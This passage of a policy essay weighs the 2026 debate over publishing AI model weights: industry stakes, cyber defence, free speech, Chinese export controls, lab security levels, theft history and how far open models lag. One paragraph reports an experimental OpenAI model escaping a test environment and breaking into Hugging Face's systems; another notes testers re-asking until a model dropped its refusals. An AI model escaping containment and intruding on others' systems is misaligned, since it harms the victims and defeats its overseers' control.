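Most of the original signatories stood to gain from open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that buyers who run open models on their own servers usually have no in-house chips like Google's or Amazon's, so they are natural customers for Nvidia. Dell sells servers, and several software companies on the list would benefit from cheaper models. Every model developer that signed was already publishing weights. Tom's Hardware adds that none of the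 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta began selling its closed Muse Spark the same month.

The other side also had money at stake. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, both then preparing to go public, had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mainly about money and market power. OpenAI later signed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not, but he wrote in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thought banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

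### Whether openness helps defenders

The letter's signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. An incident that same month gave them an example. According to preliminary accounts cited by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models. Hugging Face then analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model running on its own systems.

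The case supports the argument about customer control. A company investigating a break-in has good reason not to send its records to an outside service, especially when the intruder came from one of the companies that sell such services. The attack also came from a developer that mostly keeps its weights closed, so secrecy did not prevent it. But one company's investigation after the damage cannot show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

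Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers could once bring down major shopping sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

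Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, objects that equal access is bad because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish fixing their systems. He wants defenders to have a better model and to have it first. For software, the two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because a developer could give defenders a model several weeks before publishing it, much as Zuckerberg proposes to do with the government. How much this would help depends on how quickly hospitals and small businesses install fixes, and many are slow.

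A head start of a few weeks would do little against a new virus. In his July statement, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well. The letter does not mention biology, but Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not AI is involved. Screening is worth doing in any case, but their point about practical skill has become less convincing because Meta found that Muse Spark did better than human experts at laboratory troubleshooting.

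Developers may also be able to make a model safer before they publish it. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on new training methods that he thought might be promising for open weights. He wanted models tested before release to see whether such methods reduce the risk.

### Free speech and enforcement

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish, so much depends on whether weights count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they generally do not, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI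 Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. If courts agreed, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary.

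No court has settled the matter, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The precedents are mixed. The government won a temporary order against *The Progressive* in 1979, but it had to abandon many of its limits on encryption software in the 1990s, partly because of court rulings. The free-speech objection is also weaker against some of the measures officials considered in 2026. For example, a rule about which models federal agencies may use does not stop anyone from publishing. Emergency sanctions would face a different problem, because the law behind them exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

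A ban would also be difficult to enforce because the files are already on thousands of computers. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a startup that has improved one, or a modified version hosted in Europe. An inspector could not easily tell where a heavily altered model came from, and anyone determined to get a banned file could probably find a copy abroad.

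A ban would still have an effect, because large models need expensive servers, which many businesses rent from cloud companies. The government could press a fairly small number of those companies to drop Chinese models, and it might not need a law to do so. A source told Axios that procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure were already working in a way that was "slower and more durable". Such measures could reduce Chinese companies' business in America, but they would do much less to stop a criminal with a rented server overseas. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) therefore recommends relying on the firms that provide access to models, since they are often best placed to detect abuse. This would work for hosted models, including open ones, but not for copies that people run themselves.

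### Beijing's draft controls

Advocates often warn that American limits would let China dominate the field. President Xi Jinping seemed to confirm this on 17 July when he urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, as the Atlantic Council reported. But Reuters reported the same month that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models.

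On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives the state media view. The draft would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), other controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but would not cover access through websites, apps or paid interfaces. Exports of open-source technology would get simpler licensing, and anything already public would be exempt. The government took comments until 15 November but required exporters to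 register certain transfers from the day it published the draft.

Kimi K3 would therefore stay available, and Chinese developers could probably continue to publish, so the warning about ceding the field to them still holds for now. But Beijing could use even a simplified licence to hold back a future model that it considered too valuable or too dangerous to share. American companies that build on Chinese models have no assurance that the next version will be open. This strengthens the case for American open-weight models, which Lambert and Xu were already making in June. It also weakens the claim that Chinese developers will publish whatever Americans withhold, and so the argument that American restraint is always pointless.

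## The national-security case for controlling model weights

American restraint in releasing model weights can help only if the United States has a lead in AI and can protect some of it. National-security hawks think it can, but some mainly want to keep models from the Chinese government and others from terrorists, so they recommend different policies.

### Guarding the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that by 2027 companies might build artificial general intelligence, which could do most intellectual work as well as people. Because he expected this technology to decide military competition between states, he wanted the United States to guard it like the plans for a bomber or submarine. He agreed with Andreessen and Zuckerberg that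 AI companies had poor security, but concluded that the companies should fix it.

Aschenbrenner's historical model is the secrecy of the physicists who first worked on nuclear fission. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could sustain a chain reaction. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe, with no American figures to check against, measured graphite wrongly, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb, which is probably too strong a claim. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but army officials thought pure graphite would cost too much. Germany also spent far less than America did. Still, Fermi's silence did the United States little harm and denied a rival an easy way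 to check its work.

Aschenbrenner admitted that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not help China much. He worried about later models that could do AI research themselves. If China stole one, it could run many copies to build the next, and America would lose its lead. He thought protecting training methods was even more urgent than protecting weights, because the methods could be as useful as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He wanted vetted staff working in secure rooms, and data centres cut off from the internet. He thought only the government could protect the companies against China's best spies.

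### Keeping models from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, take a different view. They call security against a superpower "implausible". Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would send their talent abroad. Moving everyone else to an isolated site would slow the work further and might provoke a rival to sabotage it. The authors would settle for security that stops terrorist groups and disloyal employees.

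They think that publishing a model capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to China. Governments can deter each other, but terrorists are less predictable and more likely to use a biological weapon. They therefore suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

Three months later Wang joined Meta to lead its AI work. The first Muse Spark did better than human experts at laboratory troubleshooting before Meta added safeguards, so whether Muse Spark Open crosses the line Wang proposed depends largely on how easily an attacker can undo its safety training.

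### Control without a ban

Dario Amodei, who opposes banning open-weight models, fears both China and terrorists. In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that his main worry is an authoritarian government building more powerful models than America's and using them for military dominance or repression. This danger is the same whether or not the models have open weights. He thought the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services.

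He asked for three measures: stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing would have to be global and that China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Action against distillation would also protect Anthropic's sales, although he denies that this is his aim.

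Dean Ball, who drafted much of the White House's 2025 AI plan and now works at OpenAI, is more pessimistic about open weights. In posts that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *On Kimi K3*, he calls open-weight models "effectively ungovernable". He also thinks they discourage investment, because a developer earns less from a new model if people can soon download something similar. Truth on the Market replies that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Ball does not want to ban Chinese models, and he thought Kimi K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous. But he expects governments to stop tolerating open releases at some level of capability, and thinks that level is getting close.

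Dean Ball is also wary of official secrecy. In June, shortly before he joined OpenAI, he discussed the government's new voluntary testing programme on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). Intelligence agencies would run most of the tests, and the details would be classified. Ball worried that officials would use secret standards to judge models the public had never heard of. He argued that a society works out how to handle a new technology through many people dealing with it at once, and that a small circle of officials who know little about AI would do this badly. This is a good objection to copying nuclear secrecy, and Ball makes it even though he thinks some weights may have to stay closed.

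### Would China steal the weights anyway?

The risk of theft is a good reason to publish model weights only if nobody can prevent or delay the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 security and AI experts and defines five levels of protection. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples of protection |
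|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Multifactor login; weights on a few monitored systems |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; guarded or locked data centres |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no personal devices near the weights |
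| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft because the weights file is so large. At one megabit per second, copying Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days, which gives guards time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were very useful, while others thought they would fail and also harm ordinary use. The experts disagreed even more about how to stop the strongest states. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND concluded that nobody could reach level 5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

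Companies rarely say how secure they are. In 2024 Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on its own scale, according to Aschenbrenner. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection against criminals and most insiders, but not against the most sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said some weights were still on researchers' own machines, although he expected companies to increasingly keep them inside data centres.

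The best-documented losses have been leaks and insider theft, not a foreign agency copying a closed frontier model. Someone leaked the first Llama in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, pasted confidential files about the company's AI systems into Apple's Notes app, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. These cases show that insiders can get material out, but they do not show how often China succeeds, since undetected theft leaves no public record.

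Soviet espionage is a better test of whether secrecy can still delay a rival after a leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy more than four years later, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway judged that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. By that estimate, the theft shortened the American monopoly by two or three years, to four.

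Most of those four years were spent making plutonium, since Soviet engineers had to find uranium and build a reactor before they could use the stolen bomb design. A country with enough chips could run stolen weights immediately. The Soviet case is therefore better evidence that China would face a delay if it stole training methods, because it would still have to train a model.

### A lead measured in months

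The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an American model is seven months ahead of anything China can build, and there is a 50% chance that China steals it immediately. If the developer keeps the weights closed, the United States keeps its full lead half the time and loses it otherwise, for an average lead of 3.5 months. If the developer publishes the weights, the United States loses the whole lead. Even with a 90% chance of theft, keeping the weights closed preserves an average lead of three weeks. If the theft takes three months instead of happening immediately, the average lead in the 50% case rises to five months.

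Open-weight advocates reply that secrecy also slows one's own side. Researchers repeat work others have already done, security rules exclude talented foreigners, and startups cannot improve the models. Aschenbrenner accepts that security might slow a company by 10% but thinks it is better to advance at 90% speed and keep the results than to have China steal everything.

In the example, a 10% slowdown means losing 1.2 months of progress in the first year. That reduces the lead to 5.8 months and the average to 2.9, which is still better than nothing. After five years, the loss reaches six months and nearly eliminates the lead. The advocates' reply is therefore weak against a short period of secrecy but much stronger against a permanent system like the one for nuclear weapons. They still have to show that openness helps Americans more than it helps the Chinese developers who download the same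 files.

### How far behind open models are

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

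The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. AISI trusted the results from the short tasks more than those from the simulated networks, because it had many tasks but only a few networks, and the networks had no active defenders. Safeguards made little difference. When another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, the testers repeated the request a few times.

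*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes a broader comparison. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same overall score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, so by this measure the gap at release has changed little in over two years.

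Most other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot train their models for tests they have never seen, so private results are probably closer to real ability. These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the actual American lead is larger, and someone who stole the weights of those models could close the whole gap.

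Even a lag of a few months may be useful. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get similar models without safeguards. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander assumes closed models lead by about six months and thinks people could use that time to learn of dangers from them and plan. He opposes fighting for an early ban on open weights because he expects governments to act after the first serious harm. He admits that with biological weapons, there might be no smaller incident to warn governments first.

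### Why the gap is small

One possible reason is distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a busy ordinary customer could match, so the accounts would be hard to spot one by one.

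These figures show how much Anthropic thinks its rivals copied, but they don't measure how much the copying helped. Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but cannot put it ahead. Ball did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Mowshowitz thought it was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story", and quoted a guess by the researcher Gavin Leech that it accounted for 15% of the model's unusually large gains on tests. One user found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten, which suggests that its training data included text written by Claude but is weak evidence of where its abilities came from.

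Moonshot's own engineering explains some of the rest. The company said new designs and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. K3 was also the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion weights.

Smuggled chips probably helped Chinese companies too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Nobody has shown how much these chips narrowed the gap.

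Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would pull far ahead unless their training methods leaked. Two years later the gap is small, so either the methods leaked or Chinese researchers found good enough ones themselves, or both. If the methods leaked, the case for better security is stronger. If Chinese researchers found their own, as Ball's view of K3 suggests, secrecy delays Chinese developers less than Aschenbrenner expected. Better security would be hard to achieve in any case. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

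### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported the clearest public example of a rival military using American open weights. Researchers at Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to gather and process intelligence. They said they had trained the resulting model, ChatBIT, on about 100,000 military dialogue records, a small amount for a language model.

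Meta replied that its terms prohibited any use by the Chinese army. It also called a single outdated model irrelevant when China was spending more than a trillion dollars on AI. Days later, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use and opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

The ChatBIT case shows that a licence cannot keep published weights from a foreign army. It is weaker evidence of military harm, because the model was small and nobody showed that Chinese forces had used it in the field. Two years later, China's army can choose from Chinese models better than anything Meta has published, so it has less to gain from American weights.

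### Why hawks control chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments should treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Only a few companies can make the chips, inspectors can count them, and nobody can copy one over the internet. The paper proposes licensing each sale and sending inspectors to check that buyers still have their chips. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if someone took it to a prohibited country. Governments cannot apply any of these controls to a file of model weights.

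Chip shortages seem to hold China back. After announcing K3, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. But Ball thinks the shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, since they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. If he is right, American export controls have encouraged the open releases that some officials now want to restrict.

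The comparison between chips and uranium has limits. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on physics, but better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. Chip controls also do little to stop a terrorist from running published weights on a rented server, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes restricting the most dangerous weights too. Governments have not treated chips much like uranium either. The United States has eased its controls. Cognitive Revolution noted in June 2026 that the Chinese government has restricted purchases of the American chips on offer.
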